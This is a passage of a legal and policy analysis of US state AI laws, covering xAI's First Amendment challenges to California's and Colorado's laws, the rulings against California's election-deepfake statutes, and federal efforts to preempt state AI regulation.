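- Strict scrutiny is the usual test when a state tells someone what to say. The state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely can.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.
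- The most lenient test, named after the case *Zauderer*, applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures. They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

Bernal treated the data summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court had used the more lenient test only against misleading advertising. He thought it too early to decide whether California had required more than necessary, and warned that xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

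xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California told the court in July that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, argued for a relaxed standard in a brief described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

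The Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions on disclosure laws reached different results. It upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket. It blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, but suggested that the state could require them to publish their existing policies. It also blocked a law that required online services to report on the risks they posed to children, because the law made companies give opinions about harmful content. Courts have rejected cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger.

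These decisions suggest that some parts of SB 53 would withstand a free speech challenge better than others. A frontier AI framework describes the developer's own policy, much like a social media site's terms of service. The required summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more vulnerable because they call for judgment on a disputed scientific question. California could reply that a developer is free to conclude that the risk is negligible. This freedom, which critics consider a weakness of SB 53, may help the law survive a challenge. No developer appears to have brought one.

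### The election-deepfake rulings

California did much worse in court when it regulated political content directly. In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The state soon enacted AB 2839, which restricted deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label it. Kohls sued, and in October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839, about two weeks after Newsom signed it.

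Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025. He held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment because it restricted political speech according to its content and the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections. He found that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Existing federal law can therefore preempt a state AI law. But Section 230 is unlikely to help a frontier developer that fails to publish a framework, because the framework is the developer's own document.

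A duty further removed from political speech can survive a free speech defense, as BIPA did in 2021. Clearview AI argued that the First Amendment protected its collection of face data, but an Illinois court let the ACLU's suit under the law proceed. The parties settled the next year, and the settlement limited which customers Clearview could serve.

### Enforcement stops without a ruling

The Colorado court has not ruled on any of xAI's claims. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked it to pause the case because legislators might change the law. Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, agreed and told Weiser not to begin enforcement or investigations. The order covers violations of SB 24-205 or of any law "replacing or amending" it that legislators passed in the same session, which includes SB 26-189.

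The suspension covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to make that request. Colorado apparently has not adopted them yet, so the 28 days have probably not started.

If he adopts the rules on December 31, xAI could wait until January 28 to file. If the court then took 37 days to rule, as a Minnesota court did in another xAI case, it would decide on March 6, and the protected period would end on March 20. Colorado could never penalize violations from the law's first 79 days. If a fixable violation occurred on March 21, the state would generally have to allow 60 days to fix it, so the first lawsuit might not come before late May. Later rules or a slower ruling would push back the dates that follow.

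The order's wording is not limited to xAI, so it seems to protect even a Denver landlord with no connection to the company. The law still takes effect on January 1, and other discrimination laws still apply, but a company that ignores the new duties faces no state penalty at first. The order does not cover what happens if xAI never files its request, in which case the attorney general would presumably have to ask the court to lift the suspension.

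Weiser will have left office by then. Colorado voters chose Jena Griswold, the secretary of state, to succeed him, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. She will take over both defending and enforcing the law, which will require lawyers from an office that got little extra money for the new law.

Companies respond to a pending suit before any judge rules. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) advised employers in the spring to prepare for the original law to take effect on June 30, but to watch the suit in case it meant they no longer had to comply. Employers that prepared spent money on a law that never took effect, so more employers may wait next time.

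In Minnesota, xAI failed to stop a law that bans AI tools for creating realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. It sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect and nearly three months after the governor signed it. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge denied an injunction on September 4 mainly because of this delay, without discussing whether xAI was likely to win. xAI appealed. A state that contests an injunction can therefore keep enforcing its law while the case goes on. Colorado, however, had a reason to agree to pause its own law, because its legislature was about to replace it.

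### What Washington can do

Congress came closest to blocking state AI laws in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of them for ten years. Senators tried to keep the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the US attorney general to form a task force to fight state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered too burdensome, according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026), and threatened some states' broadband funding. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that the intervention in Colorado was the administration's first court action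 against a state AI law.

An executive order cannot repeal or suspend a state law, because it only directs federal agencies. An agency can sometimes override state rules, but only with authority Congress has given it. A lawsuit can stop enforcement, but if the state contests it, the federal government must persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. A new federal statute can displace valid state laws across the country at once.

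The order did not stop the states from legislating. New York finished the RAISE Act and Illinois enacted SB 315 after Trump signed it. By June 2026 state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that they had moved from broad laws, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias, to more targeted ones. But the threat may have influenced what legislators were willing to pass, and a count of bills does not include those they decided not to write.

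The administration continued to seek preemption in March 2026, when it published a legislative framework for Congress. According to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, a later proposal against state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably suspend much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Local Law 144 regulates employers and BIPA regulates data collection, so both would probably survive. SB 26-189 might lose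 its duties on developers but keep those on businesses that use their software.

By December, the main frontier AI proposals had moved away from preemption. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None has become law, and any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

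### One national rule or many

A developer offers the same model in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set policy for people in other states, who did not elect its legislators. A federal regulator could also use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that state officials cannot see. A single set of rules also costs less to follow than many different ones, which matters most to small companies.

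States differ in which automated decisions they regulate. California's privacy regulations on automated decision software start on the same day as Colorado's SB 26-189. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, the California rules apply only when a business decides without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who understands the output, analyzes it with other information and can change the result. Colorado's law can apply even when software only assists a decision. If a lender's trained employee weighs each software score alongside other evidence and can overrule it, California's rules would not cover the software, but Colorado's would if the score materially influenced the outcome.

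The argument that state laws create a patchwork is weaker for frontier models, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions. Where the three laws differ, a developer can usually follow the strictest. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

Supporters of state laws can point out that Congress has had years to pass a general AI law and still has not. States have also produced evidence that a single national rule could not. Illinois and Texas adopted similar biometric duties, but Illinois relied on private suits and Texas on its attorney general, and the results showed what each does well. If Congress had adopted Local Law 144's definition nationwide in 2021, employers everywhere could have exempted themselves in the same way, and no state could have tried a better definition.

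State experiments also have drawbacks. A company may have to deal with a flawed law in every state that passes one, and a failed attempt to regulate catastrophic risk could harm people far beyond the state that tried it. These drawbacks are a strong reason to set a national minimum, but a weak reason to stop states from going further. Some requirements would still be duplicated under a national minimum, but legislators can reduce the duplication, as SB 53 already allows for incident reports.
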